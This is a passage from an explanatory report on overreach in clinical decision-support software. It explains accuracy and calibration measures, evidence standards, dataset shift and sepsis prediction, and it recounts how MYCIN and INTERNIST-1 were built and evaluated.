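# Overreach in Clinical AI: Lessons from Expert Systems, Watson for Oncology and Sepsis Prediction

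## How medical software is tested and what counts as overreach

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors and nurses information or advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a risk score or a suggested drug. Researchers have built such systems since the early 1970s, at first from rules that experts wrote down and later from statistical patterns in patient records and images. Many of these systems did well in tests, but far fewer have measurably helped patients. Some spread through hospitals before anyone had checked whether they helped.

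Fihn, Saria and colleagues (2019), in *Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Settings*, found many papers on building and validating risk models but little data on their successful use in care. Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimated that by 2024 researchers had published nearly 250,000 articles presenting new prediction models, which turn facts about a patient into the probability of a disease or a future event. Of the 109 such articles they examined from a random sample, only 14 reported a test on patients from another place or period. Only 37 included the finished model, without which outsiders can hardly test it.

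### Three forms of overreach

Overreach means claiming, selling or using a system beyond what the evidence for it supports. A seller overreaches by advertising better care when its program has only matched specialists on a set of stored cases. Putting a system into routine care before adequate testing is also overreach, called overdeployment, whatever the seller promised. A third form occurs when software moves from advising to deciding, but the evidence supports using it only for advice.

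The move from advising to deciding is the hardest kind of overreach to spot. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) takes up an older distinction between assistive rules, which give a probability and leave the next step to the clinician, and directive rules, which recommend a test or a treatment. A directive rule needs more evidence, because an accurate probability doesn't show that acting on it helps. A rule can change from assistive to directive without anyone announcing it. A hospital that sets an alarm to go off at a certain risk score has already made part of the decision. If staff then follow the alarm by default, even when it is wrong (automation bias), the software in practice makes a decision that is formally the clinician's.

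Whether something counts as overreach depends on what people knew when they made the claim or switched the system on. A hospital that installs a system on thin evidence has overreached, even if the system turns out to work. Failure alone doesn't show overreach, because a system can fail after careful testing.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Developers of software that raises alarms usually report its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. A doctor cannot judge from either figure how likely an alarm is to be true. That requires the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, and this depends heavily on how common the condition is.

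A hypothetical hospital runs a program on 1,000 patients, 5% of whom have a disease. The program has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the disease | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Without the disease | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All patients | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The program finds 40 of the 50 sick patients and raises 95 false alarms along the way. Its positive predictive value is 40 out of 135, or about 30%, so roughly seven alarms in ten are false. The reason is simple: healthy patients outnumber sick ones nineteen to one, and a 10% error rate among so many people swamps the correct alarms. With *p* for the share of patients who have the disease, the general formula is:

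positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The same program would have a positive predictive value of 67% in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, but only about 7% in a screening programme where 1% have it. Whether 95 false alarms are too many depends on what each one leads to, since a biopsy is a much greater burden than a second look at a chart. Even alarms that need only a quick check add up, and clinicians who have seen many false ones tend to ignore the rest, which is known as alert fatigue.

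Many systems give a score instead of a yes or no, and the hospital picks the cut-off. The usual measure of how well such a score works is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The AUC doesn't change with how common the disease is, which makes it useful for comparing models, but a model with a good AUC can still produce many false alarms when the condition is rare. The invented program has an AUC of 0.85 if it gives only a yes or a no and ties count as half.

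The AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted risks are accurate. Doubling every patient's predicted risk would not change their ranking, so the AUC would stay the same. Calibration measures this accuracy. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 should have the event. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from a study of two heart-risk models on 2 million British patients. The AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham model. But doctors who treated every man with a predicted risk of 20% or more would have selected 110 in 1,000 men with QRISK2 and 206 in 1,000 with Framingham, which overestimated risk. Researchers check calibration far less often than they should. Of the 109 articles that Arshi and colleagues examined, 80% reported how well the model separated patients,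 but only 28% reported calibration.

### The ladder of evidence

Methodologists rank the evidence for medical software by how directly it measures effects on patients. Cowley and colleagues use five levels, and *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) uses six. The order is much the same in both, and four levels are enough to follow the history of the field: accuracy on the developer's own data, external validation, effect on clinicians' decisions, and effect on patients' outcomes.

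Accuracy on the developer's own data shows that the data contain some signal, but it overstates the model's performance because the model partly fits quirks of the patients it learned from. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) showed how large this effect can be. They used records of 20,207 injured patients to predict death in hospital, giving their models four real predictors and ten of pure noise. A model built on all the records had an AUC of 0.815. When they built models on small samples and tested each on its own sample, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. Developers can correct for this by setting some patients aside or resampling the data, but the patients still all come from one source. Collins and colleagues object to the common practice of calling a randomly held-back portion "independent".

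External validation tests the finished model on patients from another place or period, and performance usually drops. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81% were less accurate on outside data and AUC fell by at least 0.1 for nearly a quarter. The drop can be steeper for skin images. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a 2019 competition in which the best algorithm had a balanced accuracy (its average success rate across the diagnoses) of 82.0% on a familiar set of images and 58.8% on a set closer to everyday practice.

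Passing a test in one new hospital shows only that a model worked in that hospital. Under the scheme of Cowley and colleagues, one successful outside test permits cautious use in similar patients. Repeated success in varied settings lets clinicians trust the model's predictions, but not yet use it as a rule for treatment. Collins and colleagues dislike even the phrase "validated model", since performance varies between places and over time and no study can permanently establish that a model works.

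### Dataset shift

When a model performs poorly outside the setting where it was developed, the usual cause is dataset shift, a change in patients, practice or record-keeping that makes the training data unrepresentative. A model learns from the joint distribution of inputs *x* (age, test results, pixels) and outcomes *y* (disease or no disease). If that distribution differs where the model is used, what it learned may no longer hold. Another hospital may have different scanners or older patients, and the same hospital may change its treatment protocols or see different illnesses in winter.

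Calibration tends to suffer more than ranking. A model from a university hospital, where the disease is common, will often overestimate risk in a district hospital where it's rare, even if it still ranks sicker patients higher. Shift can also be sudden. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, alerts from a widely used model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, jumped when the pandemic began, although the hospitals had fewer patients because they had cancelled planned surgery. Both problems are reasons for local validation, in which a hospital tests a model on its own patients before switching it on and keeps testing afterwards.

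### Predictions that come too late

A model can stay accurate in a new hospital and still be no help if it relies on signs of what doctors have already done. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes a program trained to find collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Most of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat it. The program did far worse on cases without a drain than its overall score suggested. Those patients were untreated, so an alarm would have mattered for them.

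Patient records contain many traces of doctors' worry. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained a model on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. They gave it basic facts about each patient and the charges from the first day in hospital, but no test results or vital signs. It predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, against 0.95 for a well-known model that used full records. The comparison is rough, because the full-record model came from only two hospitals, but charges can still help predict death because they show what doctors ordered, and doctors order more when they're worried. The timing of a test can also reflect that worry. The same paper cites a finding that patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at an unusual hour survived less often, on average, than patients with an abnormal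 count.

Such a model is useless as a warning to the doctor who ordered the tests, but it may still have other uses. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest comparing its predictions with those of a program that reads the scan itself, to catch cases where the doctor's actions don't match the image.

The timing problem is acute in sepsis because treatment has to start early and patients take time to meet the formal definition. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics, which was on average 7 hours before the patient met the definition. A model that predicts the formal onset two hours ahead would count as early in a test, but its alert would come, on average, five hours after those clinicians would have started antibiotics. Kamran, Tjandra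 and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the AUC of the original Epic Sepsis Model fell from 0.87 to 0.47 when they counted only predictions from before treatment began. Its successor holds up much better on a similar check in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

### Evidence from use

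To find out whether software changes what clinicians do, researchers have to observe them working with and without it. The Ottawa Ankle Rule, a short set of criteria for deciding which injured ankles need an X-ray, did change what clinicians do. Emergency doctors had been ordering many X-rays of ankles that most of them thought were unbroken. Cowley and colleagues recount that the rule reduced both X-rays and costs, and that 70% of Canadian and British emergency clinicians in one survey said they used it often. Because the problem was unnecessary X-rays, ordering fewer of them was most of the goal. In other cases, a changed decision is weaker evidence of benefit. A program that leads to more biopsies may be finding cancers early or may be sending healthy people for needless procedures, and a study that counts only biopsies can't distinguish the two.

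Only a study of outcomes, such as deaths, complications or quality of life, can show whether the software helps patients. The strongest design randomly assigns patients or whole hospitals to care with or without the software. A good result shows that the system helped patients when used as it was in those hospitals. It doesn't guarantee the same benefit elsewhere or after the vendor changes the model. Such trials are also slow and expensive, and few products have been through one.

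Of 173 radiology AI products on sale in Europe in 2023, Antonissen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed evidence for 34% and only evidence of feasibility or accuracy for another 35%. The remaining 31%, up from 18% in 2020, had at least one paper that went beyond accuracy to study effects such as those on radiologists' judgements, treatment, outcomes or costs. American figures look worse. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public summaries for 691 devices that the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had cleared by July 2023. Three summaries reported patient outcomes, and only 43 gave a positive predictive value, which a buyer could use to work out how many alarms would be false.

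In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) extended the count to December 2025 and linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials. The true number is probably higher, because the search followed registry links in the FDA's summary pages and would miss any trial those pages don't mention. Even if it were ten times higher, about three quarters of the devices would have no registered trial.

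Not every product needs a trial of patient outcomes. Many brain-imaging tools only measure volumes or outline structures, and Antonissen and colleagues point out that this makes them poorly suited to such trials. Evidence of accuracy can support a vendor's claim that a program outlines a tumour as well as a technician does, but not a claim that it saves lives.

### The main cases by date

- 1972–1982: MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 give expert-level advice in the laboratory.
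- 1980–2000: Diagnostic expert systems, which reason from knowledge that specialists supply, stay out of routine care.
- 1998–2015: Computer-aided mammography spreads widely before proof of benefit.
- 2011–2022: IBM develops, sells and gives up Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments.
- 2017–2026: Hospitals adopt the Epic Sepsis Model and later its successors.
- 2018–2026: Chatbots advise patients directly.
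- 2023–2026: Clinicians take up language models, AI systems that answer questions and write in ordinary language.

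## MYCIN and INTERNIST-1: expert-level advice in the laboratory, 1972 to 1982

Doctors and engineers were trying to make computers diagnose disease well before the 1970s. Greene and Lea (2019), in *Digital Futures Past*, describe a team at Cornell that fed details of patients with blood disorders into an IBM mainframe and had it sort the symptoms and signs into clusters, which largely matched the diseases in textbooks. In 1959 another Cornell researcher, the psychiatrist Keeve Brodman, wrote that the interpretation of symptoms could be defined completely enough for a machine to do it. Ten years later the blood team was less hopeful. It could promise at most an algorithm that reproduced the textbooks, even though blood diseases are among the easier ones to lay out as a logical tree. Developers had also found their programs hard to test, because experts often disagreed about the correct diagnosis,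 and in those cases nobody could say whether the computer was right.

Expectations nevertheless stayed high. Schwartz (1970), in *Medicine and the Computer*, expected computing to change medicine by "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing the intellectual functions of the physician". He also warned of psychological, legal and organisational problems, and argued that medicine had to think about them in advance to introduce the technology acceptably. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, recalled the forecast as saying that the computer would be a powerful extension of the doctor's intellect by the year 2000. The forecast described machines that no one had yet built, but it wasn't overreach in the strict sense, since nobody was selling or installing a product on the strength of it.

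Most of the work in the 1960s relied on flow charts, pattern matching and other formal methods. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits judged these to have little or no practical value outside very narrow problems. In the early 1970s researchers turned to studying how experienced doctors solve cases, and tried to put that skill into programs. This produced the first medical expert systems. Two of the best known were MYCIN at Stanford and INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh.

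### How MYCIN worked

MYCIN recommended antibiotics for patients with serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the microbe. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the project's papers, and its opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, recounts how the work began. Edward Shortliffe was a medical student who had just discovered artificial intelligence, and Bruce Buchanan was a computer scientist. The physicians Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline supplied the early medical knowledge. The group first wanted a program that would monitor prescriptions and warn doctors about bad ones. That would have required linking three Stanford computers, and the program would have needed expert knowledge of antibiotics anyway. So they postponed the links and built a consultant that recommended a treatment after a doctor typed in the facts about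 a patient.

The program had two main parts. The knowledge base held the medical knowledge, mostly as if-then rules. The inference engine, which contained no medical knowledge, worked out which rules to apply and in what order. Because the two were separate, Shortliffe could change a rule quickly and show Cohen and Axline the effect.

A program can run such rules in two directions. Forward chaining starts from known facts: given A, and the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", the program concludes B and then C. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, which starts from the goal. To determine whether C is true, the program finds the rule "if B, then C", which requires B. It then finds the rule "if A, then B", which requires A. If no rule concludes A, the program asks the doctor.

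With simplified rules, a consultation might go like this:

1. The goal is to recommend a treatment. The program starts from a rule: if the patient has an organism that needs treatment, then choose the best drugs for it.
2. To establish whether there is such an organism, the program looks for rules that conclude that one is present. One of them might be: if the patient has meningitis and has had headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week, then there is some evidence of tuberculosis.
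3. No rule concludes how long the symptoms have lasted, so the program puts the question to the doctor.
4. The answer settles the tuberculosis rule. The program works through its rules for other organisms in the same way and then selects drugs to cover the likely ones.

The questions therefore followed a line of reasoning, and the doctor could ask the program to justify a recommendation. Cohen and Axline had found chained rules easier to understand and criticise than a large network of linked facts, the alternative the team considered.

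Rules became harder to manage as their number grew. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits point out that the writer of the rules must anticipate how each one will interact with every other, and that new rules often interfere with old ones in unexpected ways. MYCIN's builders knew of the problem and advised developers to keep a library of old cases and rerun them after every round of changes, to catch any case the program once handled well and now got wrong.

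### Certainty factors

Few medical rules hold every time, and several weak clues may point to the same microbe. The MYCIN team asked experts to rate how strongly a piece of evidence supported or counted against a conclusion, and the program used these ratings as numbers from 0 to 1. A conclusion's certainty factor was the total support for it minus the total evidence against it.

When two findings supported the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as follows:

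combined support = *a* + *b*(1 − *a*)

Two findings with strengths of 0.6 and 0.4 give a combined support of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. The first finding closes 60% of the gap between no support and full certainty, and the second closes 40% of what is left. The order makes no difference and the total can't exceed 1. A third finding with a strength of 0.5 would raise the support to 0.88.

If other findings counted against the conclusion with a combined strength of 0.3, support of 0.76 would leave a certainty factor of 0.46. When rules were chained, uncertainty in one conclusion also reduced the support for the next. If the program had reached an intermediate conclusion with a certainty of 0.8, and a rule with a strength of 0.7 used that conclusion, the support for the final conclusion was 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

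Shortliffe and Buchanan devised the scheme by intuition and offered it as an alternative to probability theory. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, showed that much of it was equivalent to probability theory. In this interpretation, a strength of 0.6 means that the finding removes 60% of the probability that the patient does not have the disease. The combining formula then follows from the laws of probability, but only if the findings are independent among patients in general, among those with the disease and among those without it.

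That assumption restricts the numbers in ways the experts could hardly have noticed. Suppose one patient in 11 has a disease, and a finding supports that diagnosis with a strength of 0.7. The finding raises the probability of disease eightfold, from 1/11 to 8/11. A second, independent finding multiplies the probability again, but by at most 11/8, because no probability can exceed 1. This limits the second finding's strength to less than 0.04, though an expert judging that finding on its own might reasonably have rated it 0.4.

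Adams also objected to using certainty factors to rank diagnoses. A certainty factor measures how much the evidence changes belief in a conclusion, so a program that ranks by it can place a less probable diagnosis above a more probable one. If the evidence raises the probability of one diagnosis from 80% to 90%, its certainty factor is 0.5. If the same evidence raises another from 20% to 80%, its certainty factor is 0.75, so it ranks higher although it is still less likely. Nine years later, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them, and argued for a new definition.

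None of this seems to have harmed MYCIN much. Adams attributed this to its short chains of reasoning and simple hypotheses, and expected the scheme to do worse in many other fields. William Clancey and Gregory Cooper of the Stanford group tested how much the numbers attached to the rules mattered by making them coarser. The program's decisions on meningitis cases hardly changed, so the content of the rules mattered more than the numbers.

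The choice of disease probably helped too. Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, note that leaving a serious infection untreated is usually far riskier than treating it, so MYCIN covered every strongly suspected infection and didn't have to choose between them. Few areas of medicine are so forgiving, but builders of other systems copied the certainty-factor method. *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia entry, calls it the standard approach to uncertainty in rule-based systems. In the 1980s researchers found practical ways to calculate with networks of probabilities, which let medical programs follow the laws of probability properly.

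### Three evaluations of MYCIN

By 1973 the team had run about a hundred cases of bloodstream infection through the program, and Cohen and Axline were impressed with its advice. Critics had faulted other medical programs for relying on anecdotes, and the group wanted to avoid this. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter in Buchanan and Shortliffe's book, describes the three formal studies that followed.

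In the first evaluation of MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford reviewed its advice on 15 cases and approved of just under 75% of it. The team had hoped for more, and had thought that a majority of experts should approve the advice in at least 90% of cases before any doctor used the program on patients. The judges complained that they couldn't get a feel for a patient from a printout of questions and answers. Critics added that a test with Stanford judges was little evidence of how experts would rate the advice in places with other prescribing habits.

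For the second study, the team therefore recruited ten specialists, five of them from other centres, and gave them copies of the patients' charts. The team paid them a small fee, but some still took more than a year to return their forms. The developers had meanwhile refined the rules considerably, but approval was again about 75%.

In both studies the judges knew they were rating a computer. Some seemed to hold it to a different standard from a human consultant, perhaps a stricter one. One wrote that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Loyalty to a project at their own university could equally have made the Stanford judges more lenient. Blinding the judges, so that they don't know whose advice they are rating, removes both kinds of bias.

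The study also didn't measure how well human specialists would score under the same rules, so the team couldn't tell whether 75% was poor or close to the best anyone could achieve.

The third study dealt with both problems. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, had a physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods choose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The selection had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial cases, with no more than three viral ones. Eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student) read a written summary of each case and prescribed treatment. MYCIN worked from the same summaries. Including the treatment each patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

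Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the prescriptions. They saw the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, and didn't know that one of the prescribers was a program. Each specialist wrote down their own treatment, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. In the table, "acceptable" covers the first two ratings. The last column shows how often a prescriber's drugs would have failed against a treatable microbe that the patient turned out to have.

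| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases with majority approval (of 10) | Treatable microbes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
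| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, 65%. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, with a range from 42.5% to 62.5%. Compared with their scores, 65% was a good result, though on its own it would have looked like a step back from the 75% of the earlier studies.

MYCIN beat the best-rated faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. The paper's statistical test shows that the ten prescribers did not all perform equally, as expected with a student among them, but it doesn't establish that MYCIN was better than the faculty. Yu and colleagues wrote only that the program compared favourably with the specialists.

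*The Problem of Evaluation* reports a later analysis of the same data that weakens the impression that MYCIN outperformed experts. In this analysis, the judges' own prescriptions were also rated, by the other judges where possible. Four of the eight judges scored higher than all ten original prescribers, including MYCIN.

The same analysis found that any two judges disagreed about whether a prescription was acceptable roughly four times in ten. For example, in one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, the program recommended penicillin for meningococcal meningitis. Four judges had chosen the same drug. The other four wanted to add a second antibiotic until the laboratory had identified the microbe, and they marked penicillin alone as unacceptable.

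Expert approval was also not the same as effective treatment. The lowest-rated faculty member never missed a treatable microbe, while the fellow, who was rated much higher, missed one. The doctors who had treated the patients also missed none, but they prescribed two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight a single drug or none would have been enough.

The team defended expert opinion as the standard by arguing that nothing better was available. Patients sometimes die after the best treatment and recover after the wrong one, so outcomes in a handful of cases are weak evidence of how good the advice was. The laboratory may also eventually find a microbe that no specialist would have suspected. Judged against expert opinion, MYCIN was "correct" whenever it agreed with the experts, even if they were all wrong. Later developers have often used a similar measure called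 concordance, the rate at which a system's recommendations agree with those of a chosen group of doctors. Concordance can show that a program behaves like those doctors, but not that their patients do well.

Each prescriber's 80 ratings also came from only ten selected cases, so one unusual case could shift a score by up to ten percentage points. The cases were harder and more varied than typical admissions, which made them a demanding test but a poor guide to how often MYCIN would be right with future patients. Yu and colleagues acknowledged the small number of cases, explained that the judges' time had limited it, and pointed to several hundred other cases on which they had tried the program.

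MYCIN also received written summaries in which someone had already picked out the relevant findings. At a bedside, a doctor in a hurry would have had to pick out those findings. Because the evaluation took place on paper, it couldn't show whether doctors would follow the advice or whether patients would benefit. Yu and colleagues wrote that the data "demonstrate the program's reliability", but ten cases are too few to support that claim. In the same paragraph, though, they called for studies in a clinical setting and listed acceptance by doctors, effects on patient care, cost and legal questions as unresolved.

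### How INTERNIST-1 worked

MYCIN covered a small part of medicine, while INTERNIST-1 was meant to cover all of internal medicine, including patients with several diseases at once. Its medical knowledge came largely from Jack Myers, a nationally known diagnostician who had chaired the University of Pittsburgh's department of medicine until 1970. Myers recalls in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that some people jokingly called the program "Jack in the box". To build it, the computer scientist Harry Pople had Myers think aloud over difficult cases and tried to write programs that worked the same way.

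The first version reasoned from the causes and mechanisms of disease. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that the team abandoned it after a year because running times grew exponentially with the number of findings. The team switched to a simpler design that compared the patient with a stored profile of each disease. Miller had joined as a medical student just as the team made this switch.

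To build each disease profile, a volunteer, often a senior medical student, read between 50 and 250 articles over two to four weeks and listed the findings that at least two separate groups had reliably reported. Myers and his colleagues then went through the list in a seminar. By 1982 the knowledge base had taken 15 person-years and covered over 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings.

Every finding in a profile carried two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, told the program how strongly the finding should suggest this disease: 0 meant that the finding was too common to suggest anything in particular, and 5 that it occurred in this disease alone. The frequency, from 1 to 5, recorded how often patients with the disease had the finding, from rarely to essentially always. These are some of the lines for alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking:

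| Finding | Evoking strength | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0 | 4 |
| Recent vomiting | 0 | 4 |
| Jaundice | 1 | 3 |
| Recent alcohol intake | 2 | 4 |
| Mallory bodies (protein clumps) in a liver biopsy | 3 | 3 |

Most patients with alcoholic hepatitis have a fever, but so do patients with many other illnesses, so fever gets a high frequency and an evoking strength of zero. Mallory bodies occur in only about half of the patients but are much stronger evidence of the disease. Evoking strength corresponds loosely to positive predictive value and frequency to sensitivity, though the evoking strengths came mostly from the judgement of Myers and other senior doctors.

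Each finding's import, a third number, was the same for every disease. It ran from 1, for a finding that healthy people often have, to 5, for one that the final diagnosis had to explain.

Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, set out how the program turned these numbers into a score for each disease:

- It added points for every finding that the disease explained: 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80 for evoking strengths of 0 to 5.
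- It subtracted points for every expected finding that the patient didn't have: 1, 4, 7, 15 or 30 for frequencies of 1 to 5.
- It subtracted points for every finding that the disease left unexplained: 2, 6, 10, 20 or 40 for imports of 1 to 5.
- It added a bonus if the disease had a known link to one that the program had already diagnosed.

Alcoholic hepatitis scores 1 + 4 + 10 + 20 = 35 points for a patient with fever, jaundice, recent drinking and Mallory bodies. If the patient hasn't been vomiting, the score drops by 15, and an unexplained finding of import 3 lowers it by another 10, to 10 points.

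The program evaluated a disease by how far its total exceeded those of competing diseases, so it needed a way to tell a competitor from a second illness. It treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise, the patient might have both.

The program diagnosed a disease if it had no competitors or led the nearest one by at least 90 points. If the lead was smaller, the program asked more questions, which it chose based on the size of the lead and the number of close competitors. For example, if a single competitor was 46 to 89 points behind, the program asked about findings that could confirm the leading disease. After reaching a diagnosis, it set aside all the findings that the disease could explain and started again on the rest, which allowed it to diagnose several diseases in one patient. But it couldn't take a diagnosis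 back, even if later answers contradicted it.

### The 1982 test on published cases

The team tested the program on cases from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, an invited doctor, the discussant, reasons from the patient's record towards a diagnosis, and a pathologist then reveals the answer. The pathologist's findings were a firmer standard than the expert opinion used in the MYCIN studies.

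The team took cases from 1969, a year it had not used during development, and left the knowledge base unchanged throughout. It reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 in which INTERNIST-1 had a profile for every major disease. Those 19 patients had 43 major diagnoses in total.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated definitely | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, as the leading possibility | 8 | 5 | 6 |
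| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses put forward | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, while the treating clinicians found 28 and the discussants found 35. It proposed slightly fewer wrong diagnoses than either group. In 11 of its 18 misses, the clinicians, the discussant or both had also missed the disease. The journal had printed these cases because they were hard, so this was a remarkable performance for a program that added up points from rough five-step scales.

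The selection of cases favored the program, though. Miller and colleagues excluded 23 of the 42 because the program had no profile for a disease in them and so could not have named it, whereas the clinicians and discussants were not limited to a fixed list of diseases. The exclusion was fair for testing the program's reasoning, but a doctor with a puzzling patient doesn't know in advance whether the answer is in the knowledge base. The team estimated that the program covered 70–75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. At 75% coverage, it would have all the profiles it needed for only about 42% of patients with three diagnoses.

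Many of the errors came from how the disease profiles recorded findings. Each finding was marked present or absent, with little detail about when it began, exactly where it was or how severe it was.

The most obvious gap in INTERNIST-1 was its handling of time. Miller later gave the example of a patient with appendicitis, whose pain starts around the navel, moves to the lower right of the abdomen within hours and is followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, may have had lower-right pain and fever for a long time before the pain near the navel starts. INTERNIST-1 would have recorded the two patients identically except for one entry, which marked the abdominal pain as acute or chronic.

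The program had equal trouble with anatomy. In one test case, INTERNIST-1 couldn't tell whether the pancreas or the liver was pressing on the patient's stomach, and it diagnosed a liver tumour in a patient with pancreatitis. It failed twice more because it handled severity poorly, misjudging a low blood potassium level and the extent of a blood vessel disease.

The most common fault, with six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. Once the program had diagnosed a disease, it treated every finding on that disease's profile as explained. One patient had low blood potassium and hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder that results from liver failure. Low potassium was on the encephalopathy profile because it can help bring on the disorder, so the program attributed it to the encephalopathy when it should have looked for a separate cause.

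INTERNIST-1's scoring also counted related findings twice. A patient with raised bilirubin, the pigment behind jaundice, usually has it in both blood and urine, and the program added points for each as if the two findings were independent. Adams had found the same assumption in MYCIN's certainty factors.

Miller and colleagues wrote that the program was not yet reliable enough for clinical use, that published teaching cases were unsuitable for demonstrating its reliability, and that it would need a prospective trial covering accuracy, cost and danger to patients. Pople went on to design a successor that could represent causes, time and severity. Myers came to doubt that anyone could supply the knowledge it needed, because the medical literature rarely described the course of a disease in enough detail. He said he had already put a person-decade into the profiles and didn't have another person-century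 left. He and Miller kept the existing profiles and built Quick Medical Reference, a reference tool for doctors' own computers.

### Nine steps from prototype to release

From their experience with MYCIN, Buchanan and Shortliffe set out the stages that an expert system should go through:

1. Design the system and define its long-range goals.
2. Build a first prototype to show that the idea is feasible.
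3. Refine it on informal test cases, with feedback from experts and users.
4. Evaluate its performance in a structured study.
5. Evaluate in a structured study whether users accept it.
6. Run it as a service for an extended period in a prototype setting.
7. Carry out follow-up studies of its usefulness on a large scale.
8. Change the program so that it can be widely distributed.
9. Release it, with firm plans for maintenance and updates.

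The order matters because each step relies on the one before. If a program's advice is found to be good at step 4 and doctors then reject it at step 5, the developers know to look for another cause, perhaps the wording of the questions or an awkward terminal. Developers were also supposed to decide at step 1 how they would measure success, but according to Buchanan and Shortliffe, many did not.

Most systems got no further than step 3. Their builders ran a case, looked at what had gone wrong, fixed the rules and tried another, sometimes for years. Only a few had reached step 4 by 1984, and the chapter names MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, a geological program, as the main examples. Almost none had been formally studied at step 5.

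Patient outcomes are not named in any of the nine steps. The follow-up studies at step 7 were to measure efficiency, cost, acceptance and the effect on the task the system was meant to help with, and a developer could have done all of this without counting deaths or complications. The INTERNIST-1 team went further on this point by demanding a trial that assessed danger to patients.

Even so, the scheme would have ruled out most of what this report calls overdeployment, because it requires five stages of testing and field use, from informal cases to large follow-up studies, before general release. Buchanan and Shortliffe also opposed selling a system on testimonials. MYCIN had completed step 4 for meningitis. INTERNIST-1 had been through a preliminary version of that step, and its builders judged that it needed more work, which in this scheme means a return to step 3. Neither program entered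 routine care, as much because of how hospitals work day to day as because of the quality of the advice.

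## Why diagnostic expert systems stayed out of routine care, 1980 to 2000

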